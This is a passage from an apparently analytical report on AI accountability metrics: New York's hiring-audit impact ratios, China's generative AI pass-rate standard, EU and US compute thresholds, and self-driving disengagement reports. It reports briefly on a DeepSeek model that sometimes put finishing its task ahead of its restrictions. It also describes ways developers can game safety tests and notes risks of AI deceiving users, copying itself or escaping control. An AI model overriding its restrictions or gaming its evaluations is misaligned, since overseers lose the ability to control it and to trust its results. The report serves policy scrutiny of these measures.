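The combined ratio is much lower because most of group B applied to employer 2, which rejects nearly all applicants. Statisticians call this distortion Simpson's paradox. Combining data can also hide a disparity. Suppose employer 1 selected 160 of 800 applicants from group A and 20 of 200 from group B, while employer 2 selected 160 of 200 from group A and 320 of 800 from group B. Group B would have a ratio of 0.50 at each employer, but its combined selection rate would be slightly higher than group A's, at 34% compared with 32%.

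Under the rules, both employers in the table could publish 0.34, or each could commission an audit of its own records and publish 0.80. An employer that had never used the tool could also publish the 0.34. The rules set no minimum for how much of the data an employer has to contribute, and they don't require a separate ratio for each employer. So two vendors could sell identical software with ratios of 0.34 and 0.80, depending only on who their customers were and how the auditor grouped them. The same distortion can arise within one company if the auditor combines jobs that are easy to get with ones that are hard to get.

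A better rule would require a ratio for each employer and each type of job before any averaging. Both employers in the table have a ratio of 0.80, so any weighted average of the two is also 0.80.

Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all on tools from the vendor HireVue, seemed to contain results from the same analyses. JetBlue's report may therefore have included data on people who applied to Pfizer.

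### Scope and enforcement

A better formula would fix the problems described so far, but it wouldn't make employers publish their audits. In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit. The researchers' sampling list included employers whose audits they already knew about, so the true share may be lower.

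The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some won't have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs was out of scope. Two employers with the same tool can have different duties if one lets the tool's score outweigh everything else and the other gives equal weight to a manager's opinion. Outsiders can't see how an employer weighs the score, so researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

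The published audits may also be the more favorable ones. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Gerchick and colleagues later found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. That figure isn't comparable with the 9 in 386, because it counts audits rather than ratios, and an audit can contain more than 20 ratios.

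Employers have a reason to hide a low ratio, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more than the fine for breaking Local Law 144, which is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single violation. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to disparate impact cases, in which a practice harms a group whether or not anyone intended it. That December, New York State wrote disparate impact into its human rights law. Employers in the city now face less risk from federal agencies but possibly more from claims under state law, so the incentive to hide a low ratio probably remains.

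The department has done little to counter that incentive. The New York State Comptroller examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

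The department had taken those 32 companies from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The review therefore could not have caught an employer that had published nothing. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

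In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the head of the department told the City Council that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources when the law passed and had received few complaints. The misdirected calls may partly explain the low number of complaints. After the Comptroller's report, the department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. In June 2026, National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still warned employers about the enforcement gaps.

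### Whether the ratio captures discrimination

The impact ratio comes from the four-fifths rule in federal employment guidelines. Under that rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. The city adopted the calculation but not the 80% threshold.

One criticism is that the ratio does not measure accuracy. Software that chose applicants by lottery would get close to 1.00. So would software that judged men carefully on their skills and picked the same share of women at random, even though the best-qualified women would lose out. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions an interview app that gave a reporter 6 out of 9 for English competency after she had answered entirely in German. Such a tool could still have a perfect impact ratio if it were equally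 inaccurate for everyone.

A low ratio isn't proof of unlawful discrimination either. Under New York State law, an employer whose tool disadvantages one group can defend it by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory practice would work. An investigator can't settle these questions from the ratio, but can use it to decide what to examine.

The city's categories also leave out age and disability. Consumer Reports describes a tutoring company that settled a federal case over software alleged to have rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An audit by sex and race could easily have missed this. Age would be fairly easy to add to the formula, but disability is harder because applicants often don't disclose it, and a tool that works for a wheelchair user may not work for someone with a stammer.

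The case for the ratio is that a simple published number is better than none. Wright and colleagues come close to this view despite their criticisms. They think the law helps mainly by making employers pause, measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. Wright and colleagues would also like the law to set a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary and blunt one.

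A bias figure can be worse than none if people overestimate what it shows. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of "any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't appear to give the number of applicants in each group. In 2023, journalists reported that companies would have to prove their software wasn't sexist or racist, which the law has never required.

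The better argument for Local Law 144 is that it makes employers publish the counts along with the ratio. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits into one dataset because the law required the same numbers from everyone. They could also recognize a ratio above 1 as a mistake because the rules imply a maximum of 1. Anyone with each group's number of applicants and selection rate can also calculate other measures, including ones devised after the city wrote its rules. For that to work across vendors, the city would have to require separate counts for each employer and each type of job.

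## China's pass rates for generative AI

China sets pass marks for chatbots and other generative AI services, whereas New York sets none for the figure it makes employers publish. China doesn't make companies publish their results. The main requirement is that at least 90% of a service's sampled outputs contain none of 31 listed risks. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, included this requirement in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003. The State Administration for Market Regulation then included it in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025 that took effect in November 2025.

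### Legal force

Neither document is a law. The binding rules are the Interim Measures of 2023. Companies whose services could enable "social mobilisation" must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator (Euronews, 2026). SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes TC260-003 as a supporting document that sets a clear standard for this assessment.

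Under TC260-003, a company that registers a service should test it and submit a report. It may run the tests itself or hire an outside firm. If it runs them itself, the people responsible for the company, its safety assessment and its legal compliance have to sign the report.

GB/T 45654-2025 drops these instructions, but its introduction states that it supports registration, testing and evaluation. PAI Platform's *China GB/T45654-2025 (Generative AI Security Standard)*, a legal tracker, classes it as a recommended national standard. A company therefore doesn't break the law by scoring 89%, but it may struggle to register its service. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated both texts, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts of the 2025 standard are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

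### The numbers

The pass rate, which the State Administration for Market Regulation calls the qualified rate, is

qualified rate = sampled outputs that contain none of the 31 risks ÷ all sampled outputs

The company builds a bank of test questions, draws a random sample from it and checks the answers. Separate tests cover refusals and training data.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Required result |
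|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, checked by people | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Outputs, checked by software | The same 2,000 | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
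| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

Companies must also reject any source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".

All of these percentages are the same as in 2024, but only the 90% pass rate and the 5% limit on data sources are in the main text of the new standard. The refusal rates and the other training-data rates were requirements in TC260-003 and are now in an appendix marked "for reference". The list of 31 risks is also in an appendix marked "for reference", although it is needed to calculate the 90% pass rate.

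Other changes make the tests broader. The question banks must now cover every language and output type the service supports. The sample of 4,000 training items used to be drawn from all the data together, but now a separate sample of 4,000 is required for each type of data.

The standard also defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing, so a company can't improve its pass rate by filtering out bad answers. The worked example at the start of this report left this choice open. However, the standard doesn't set the number of attempts per question.

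### Two services that both score 90%

Suppose a service gives 900 acceptable answers to 1,000 questions. The 95% interval is

0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 1,000) = 0.90 ± 0.019

or about 88% to 92%. A service with a true rate of 88.5% would have about a 7% chance of passing on one sample. If the company could draw ten independent samples and report the best one, its chance would be about even, and the standard sets no limit on the number of samples.

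This margin is small compared with the effect of the mix of questions. Suppose half the questions in company A's bank are crude ("write a racist joke") and half are subtle, with the harmful request hidden in a story or a long conversation. In company B's bank, 90% of the questions are crude and 10% are subtle.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers to crude questions | 99% | 95% |
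| Acceptable answers to subtle questions | 81% | 45% |
| Score on its own questions | 90% | 90% |
| Score on A's questions | 90% | 70% |
| Score on B's questions | 97% | 90% |

Both companies pass with the same score, but B's service gives almost three times as many bad answers to subtle questions. The standard allows this because its minimums, 50 questions for each of 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14, account for only 1,130 of the 2,000 questions. The company can divide the other 870 among the risks as it likes, and it decides how hard all 2,000 are.

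The judging has the same weakness, because the standard tells each company to write its own criteria for recognising the 31 risks. Some of these risks, such as "violation of business ethics", have no further definition. A company whose reviewers miss half the bad answers could report a 90% pass rate when the true rate is 80%.

Even with identical questions and judges, a pooled rate can be high when a service fails every question on one subject. If a company writes the minimum of 50 questions on a risk, a sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 will contain about 25 of them. A service could give a bad answer to every question about terrorism, ethnic hatred and gender discrimination and still score about 92%. An answer that incites terrorism also counts the same as one that breaches business ethics.

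### A floor and a ceiling for refusals

The standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first test but fail the second, and one that answered everything would fail the first. Many developers publish only one of these rates, and requiring both is probably the best idea in the standard.

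According to The Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?*, the CAC introduced the 5% ceiling to stop chatbots from evading all political topics. The bank of questions that a model should answer must therefore cover 13 subjects, including China's political system, history and ethnic groups, with at least 20 questions on each. But 20 questions are 4% of a bank of 500, so a model could refuse every question about China's political system, answer everything else and usually stay below the ceiling.

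The company also decides which questions go into each bank. If it puts a question about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 among those the model should refuse, a refusal improves the model's score. If it leaves the question out of both banks, a refusal affects neither rate. The two rates measure how well a model follows the company's division between acceptable and unacceptable questions, but they do not test whether that division is appropriate.

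In practice, Chinese chatbots refuse many political questions. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a July 2024 Financial Times article which reported that most of them rejected questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders tested three of the main Chinese chatbots. None gave any information about Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize, and one replied, "Let's change the subject."

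These examples show censorship, but not how often the chatbots refuse ordinary questions, so they can't show whether the ceiling works. Replies that change the subject also make refusals harder to count, because the standard doesn't define a refusal. Euronews reported on a study that found Chinese chatbots often apologise or offer a justification instead of answering directly, which makes the censorship harder for users to notice.

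### What counts as safety

The 31 risks fall into five groups:

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets |
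| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | Gross errors in medical or financial information |

Safety teams anywhere would recognise much of this list. Researchers outside China who have compared Chinese and American models say that Chinese chatbots are often safer by some metrics, with less violence and pornography and less risk of steering people towards self-harm, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*. But the first group also includes harming the national image, so a chatbot could fail for accurately describing a government abuse when it would have passed by staying silent. A higher pass rate can mean less pornography, less criticism of the government or both.

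The list has no entry for help with cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons, or for a model that deceives its users or escapes human control. Some of these might fall under "other content prohibited by laws", but companies don't have to write questions about them. In 2024 TC260 told providers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to the use of AI for malware and biological or chemical weapons. It included no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the instruction.

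Chinese officials take these risks seriously elsewhere. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, warns that terrorists could use AI to design and make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons (People's Daily Online, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). The framework is not binding, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees it as a useful sign of how Chinese policymakers think about AI risks. A year later, a senior CAC official said that the risks were shifting from harmful content to autonomous actions (Global Times, *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*).

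Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* describes an assessment of DeepSeek's version 4.1 in which the model sometimes prioritized finishing its task over following its restrictions. A test of single answers can't measure such actions, because each message might have been harmless on its own. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, China has begun drafting a separate standard for AI agents, which will be mandatory, unlike GB/T 45654-2025.

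### Preparing for the test

The CAC runs its own test in addition to the company's. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that a special CAC team audited the company at its office. The company failed the first time and didn't get a clear explanation. It asked other companies for advice and passed the second time after "a bit of guessing and adjusting". The process took months. Other groups help companies through the audit.

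The official test may be harder to game than a company's own because the company doesn't know the exact criteria. But a company that guesses and adjusts until its model passes can just as easily learn what the examiners dislike as make the model safer. The CAC didn't explain why the model failed, so the employee's company couldn't tell whether it was making the model safer or just learning what the examiners disliked.

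Companies also have to prepare well beyond the written minimums to register. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that the regulator required them to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline to answer (quoted in Language Log, *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*). About half of the questions to be declined concerned political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party.

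The standard suggests that companies build a bank of questions that provoke risky outputs, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again. This is sensible engineering, but the standard does not require this bank to be separate from the one that supplies the 1,000 questions for the pass rate. If the two overlap, a high pass rate may show only that the model has learned the answers.

In an outside test, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai asked chatbots difficult questions about socialist core values. ByteDance's Doubao had the highest compliance rate, at 66.4%, according to The Asia Business Daily. That is far below 90%, but it doesn't show that Doubao failed the official assessment, for which a company can choose easy questions.

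The public usually can't compare the official results either. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. The companies may have tested many more in private. The standard requires them to tell users about a service's limitations, but not about its pass rate.

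### The state benchmark

In July 2026 a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts to build a common safety benchmark. The centre had helped to draft the existing rules in GB/T 45654-2025, but it said that current frameworks did not meet the needs of safety governance and that companies needed a standardised testing platform (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). *M3-SafetyBench*, a paper by Chinese researchers, similarly argues that existing safety benchmarks tend to rely on one kind of attack or a narrow range of tasks.

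The new benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine human oversight with stress tests and fuzzing, in which software feeds a system many unusual inputs to see what breaks it. Chen reports that it will cover 31 risks in five categories, as the standard does, so the centre is probably using the same list.

Shared questions would remove the largest source of difference between companies A and B. On A's questions, B would score 70% and fail. But the centre would also have to standardise the rest of the method, including the judge. Someone would also have to publish the scores before buyers could compare them, since a bare "pass" would not distinguish 90% from 99%.

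Companies recruited to help write the questions will know them in advance and could train their models on them, deliberately or not. The centre could invite companies to suggest types of question and keep the final set secret. It would also have to replace questions as they leaked or went out of date, which would make scores hard to compare from year to year. Keeping a few hundred secret questions unchanged from one version to the next would help show whether a higher score came from a safer model or an easier test.

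A shared test wouldn't show whether the 31 risks are the right ones, and it could make them harder to change. CSAC's 2025 guidelines on AI services for minors already cite GB/T 45654-2025 as a document their users need to apply. If the benchmark uses the same list, adding a risk, such as help with biological weapons, would mean changing the standard, the benchmark and perhaps the documents that cite them. The centre could make later changes easier by reporting a separate score for each risk, so that it could add new risks without altering the other scores.

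## Training compute as a legal measure of risk in the EU and US states

China's pass rate depends on who writes the questions and who judges the answers. In their laws on advanced AI, the European Union and three American states avoid both problems by measuring training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (such as additions and multiplications) that a developer's chips carried out to train a model. A model trained with more than a set number of operations falls under stricter rules, whatever its test results.

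Training compute is a proxy for dangerous capability. It depends mainly on a model's size and the amount of training data, and models with more of both have generally been more capable. Dangerous skills, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, are much harder to measure than compute, and testers can't look for them until the model exists.

### The thresholds

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Act defines these capabilities as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. A model that has them counts as posing "systemic risk", so its developer must assess and reduce that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture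 the most advanced models, and that training one at that level cost tens of millions of euros.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. A legislative analysis justifies the threshold by noting that companies at this level spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. New York and Illinois have adopted the same threshold in laws that take effect in January 2027.

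All three states add a test based on revenue. A company that trains a model above 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", but it is a "large frontier developer" only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In California, smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, but only large ones must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) notes that Illinois uses the same revenue threshold to determine which companies must pay for a yearly audit.

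Revenue shows which companies can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could train the world's largest model and still be exempt from the main duties.

Earlier drafts used money differently, and some of them dealt with models built from other models:

| Law | Compute | Money | Models built from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
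| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | No test | Whoever modifies a model takes on duties above a third of the original's compute |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | Covered after fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| New York's first version | Over 10^26 | Compute cost over $100 million | Covered if distilled from a covered model |
| California's SB 53, New York's amended law and Illinois's law | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties | Later training counts towards the total |

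Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another model's outputs. The first version of New York's law, as the New York State Senate printed it, would have covered the smaller model however little compute it needed. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no such clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state also switched from compute to revenue to decide which developers are large, in order to match California.

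### What counts towards the total

SB 53 gives no formula. It says only that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. The European Commission (2025) goes much further in guidelines that it published in July 2025. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

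| Developers count | Developers may leave out |
|---|---|
| The initial training run and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data (training material that a model wrote) | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights, or internal numbers, went into the new one | Training the parent model used in distillation |
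| | Training helper models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Failed experiments, and research that only taught the staff something |

Compute used to generate discarded synthetic data also counts. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it couldn't have picked the best 10 without generating the rest.

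The total can also grow after release, because the Commission treats everything the same company does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's life. A developer whose model starts at 9 × 10^24 operations must therefore keep tracking the total and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it has crossed or will cross the threshold.

### Two ways to estimate it

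For some dense language models, in which every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) works on every piece of text, the Commission offers a shortcut:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The formula multiplies by 6 because each parameter is used in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition, when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust the parameters. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations, far below the threshold.

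The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that they reach in practice. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on processors with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The 50% is an assumption, and at 35% the total would be about 4.6 × 10^23.

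Developers may use any method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. A model whose true total was 1.25 × 10^25 could therefore be honestly estimated at 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. An error of that size matters only for models near the threshold. It is small compared with the variation in the metrics discussed so far, since changing the judge or denominator can multiply an attack success rate several times.

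### A sparse model that could fall on either side

The shortcut can be very inaccurate for a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. For example, a model with 1.05 trillion parameters might use only 49 billion at a time.

| Parameters in the formula | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 | Total after 34 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Active only (49 billion) | 34 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 |
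| All (1.05 trillion) | 1.6 trillion | 2.1 × 10^26 |

If only active parameters are counted, the model's training compute just reaches the EU threshold after 34 trillion tokens and is a tenth of the American threshold. If all parameters are counted, the same training run uses 21 times the compute of the EU threshold and twice that of the American one.

The guidelines require counting only active parameters. The Commission's general rule for neural networks multiplies the number of training passes by the number of operations in each pass, and a parameter that is inactive for a token adds no operations. The hardware method gives the same answer because the chips don't perform operations for inactive parameters. The Commission uses the "total number" of parameters in its shortcut, but offers the shortcut only for dense models.

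The state laws also refer to the operations used in training, so the natural reading is that the active parameter count applies there too. But SB 53 has no annex with examples, and a developer or journalist who put the total of 1.05 trillion parameters into the usual formula would get a compute figure 21 times too high.

The active parameter count is the right measure of computation, but it may understate what the model can do. Developers build sparse models because the extra parameters let a model store more knowledge without more computation per token. If this sparse model outperforms a dense model of 49 billion parameters trained on the same data, the law will still treat the two as equal.

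### When someone else modifies the model

Under the guidelines, a company that trains an existing model further becomes legally responsible for the modified model if its own training uses more than a third of the original's compute. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company can't find out or estimate its total compute, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

The Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. In practice, the rule is mostly about the amount of data. If both companies train all of the parameters, the number of parameters cancels out:

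(6 × parameters × new tokens) ÷ (6 × parameters × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

To meet the test, a company that modifies a model trained on 30 trillion tokens would thus have to train it on more than 10 trillion new ones. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test and describes it as forward-looking. But a modification that uses very little compute can still be dangerous. For example, training a model on a few thousand examples of harmful answers could make it stop refusing requests.

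### How well compute tracks capability

A threshold works as a measure of risk only if models above it are generally more capable than models below it. In September 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than the older GPT-4.5. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, where the same amount of compute can apparently add more capability than in the initial run. A threshold set between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

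This shows that compute can put two models from the same company in the wrong order. Both could still be well above 10^25, so neither necessarily escaped the EU's rules. Counting the later stages, as the EU and the states do, doesn't solve the ordering problem, because the formula weights every operation equally.

Synthetic data and distillation cause a different problem. Suppose a company trains a dense 50-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, all generated by its own dense 400-billion-parameter model. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on one takes about 6.

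| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the small model | 3 × 10^24 |
| Writing the 10 trillion tokens | 8 × 10^24 |
| Total | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The small model is above the threshold. But if the company made the 10 trillion tokens public, it could leave out the compute used to write them and report 3 × 10^24. The Commission has a practical reason for this exception, because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. But the exception makes the total depend on whether the tokens are public, which has no effect on the model.

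Neither total includes the compute used to train the larger model, although much of the smaller model's ability comes from that training. Lawyers disagree about whether the guidelines require developers to count this compute. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) says that a distilled model inherits the compute of the original, but the Commission's annex lists the training of a parent model among the things developers need not count. The annex is more specific, but a company relying on it would want the Commission to confirm the exclusion.

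The compute that customers use to run the model doesn't count. Many models give better answers when they can work on a problem for longer or keep the best of many attempts. A customer who pays for 100 attempts at a hacking task is much more likely to succeed than one who pays for a single attempt, but the model's training compute is the same for both. The law therefore measures a model's capability before anyone decides how much to spend on running it.

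Compute also doesn't account for safeguards, so two otherwise identical models have the same total even if one has excellent protection against misuse and the other has none. The Commission doesn't let developers avoid the systemic-risk category by pointing to their safeguards, because it considers the risk still present and in need of managing. That is consistent if compute is a measure of how dangerous a model could be, but it also means that no one should use compute to compare how safe two models are.

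### The case for compute as a first filter

The best argument for using compute is that developers can estimate it before training. They have to reserve chips long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run and to notify it if they expect to exceed the threshold. A regulator that relied on capability tests would have to wait until there was a model to test, and by then the developer might already be using it internally.

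Compute is also relatively hard to dispute, because it has a unit and a developer can't lower it by choosing easier questions or a more lenient grader. The Commission can demand information from developers and compare the two estimates of compute, one based on the model and one based on the hardware. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

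People outside the company have a much harder time working out a model's training compute, because developers often keep the model's size and the amount of training data secret. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that no current model meets California's threshold, and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above the current generation. But Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 exceeds it. Neither researchers nor buyers can settle this kind of disagreement without the company's records.

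Finally, the EU uses compute only to select models for closer scrutiny. A developer whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold can argue that it isn't among the most advanced, using evidence such as benchmark results, but must meet the obligations while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the list of criteria, which starts with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and compute.

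This defence works less well for the states. SB 53 gives no official the power to add a capable model that falls below the 10^26 threshold, so the law can miss a dangerous model. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require new legislation.

### Changing the number

A fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of capability with less compute, so dangerous models may fall below the threshold. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^25 operations, so the threshold also covers models that are far less capable than the most advanced ones. The second problem especially affects the EU because it defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, while its compute threshold stays fixed.

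The AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act, which is secondary law that doesn't require reopening the whole Act. A copy of Article 51 on artificialintelligenceact.eu still listed the threshold as 10^25 in September 2026, so the Commission had probably not changed it. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model below the threshold.

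The guidelines are easier to revise than the Act. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission's consultation draft set a separate, lower threshold of 10^22 operations for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The final version raised it to 10^23 months later. The Commission can also change what counts towards the 10^25 threshold without amending the Act. For example, if it required distilled models to include the compute used to train their parent models, many small models could immediately exceed that threshold.

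California made its compute threshold harder to change. SB 1047 would have let a new state agency set the threshold from 2027, according to the California State Assembly, and an earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer. The final law requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The first report is only now coming due, so it is not yet clear whether the reviews can lead to a new threshold.

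The instructions for the review may also favour compute. The department has to aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company know before training whether the law will apply to it. A compute threshold is simple and gives companies that advance notice, but outsiders can't easily verify how much compute a company used. A capability test could hardly give notice before training, so the department might keep compute even if a test predicted danger better.

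New York's regulator will publish yearly reports from 2028, including any changes it recommends to the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the regulator's rulemaking power as broad, but the 10^26 threshold is in the statute, which a regulator can't normally rewrite. Illinois modelled its law largely on California's and New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

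This copying makes the rules consistent across the three states, but it also makes the threshold harder to change. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 and the others didn't, a developer with a model trained on 5 × 10^26 operations would still have to comply in New York and Illinois. If California lowered its threshold, developers could object that they faced different rules in each state, the problem New York amended its law to avoid.

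## Counting incidents: from self-driving cars to AI agents

Training compute, pass rates and attack success rates describe an AI system without measuring any harm it has done. Governments can also count what goes wrong while a system is operating. One of the longest records of this kind comes from California, which until April 2026 required companies testing self-driving cars to file disengagement reports.

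### What counted as a disengagement

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. For a driverless car, the second condition was instead that the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required the deactivation. Each company reported the cause of each disengagement, the type of road, and who or what had initiated it. Companies also reported how many miles each car had driven in autonomous mode each month.

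Companies had to judge for themselves what safe operation required. Suppose a test driver takes over because a cyclist is wobbling ahead. Engineers later replay the scene in a simulator and conclude that the car would have slowed down in time. One company might report this takeover and another might not. Even the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was loose about the definition. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, which is broader than the text of the rule.

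The reports also gave the type of road for disengagements but not for miles driven, so a reader could learn that most of a company's disengagements happened on city streets but not whether most of its driving did.

Journalists ranked the companies anyway, by dividing miles by disengagements. The 2019 reports gave these figures for three of the leading companies:

| Company | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
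|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 |
| Waymo | 1.45 million | 110 | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 12,221 |

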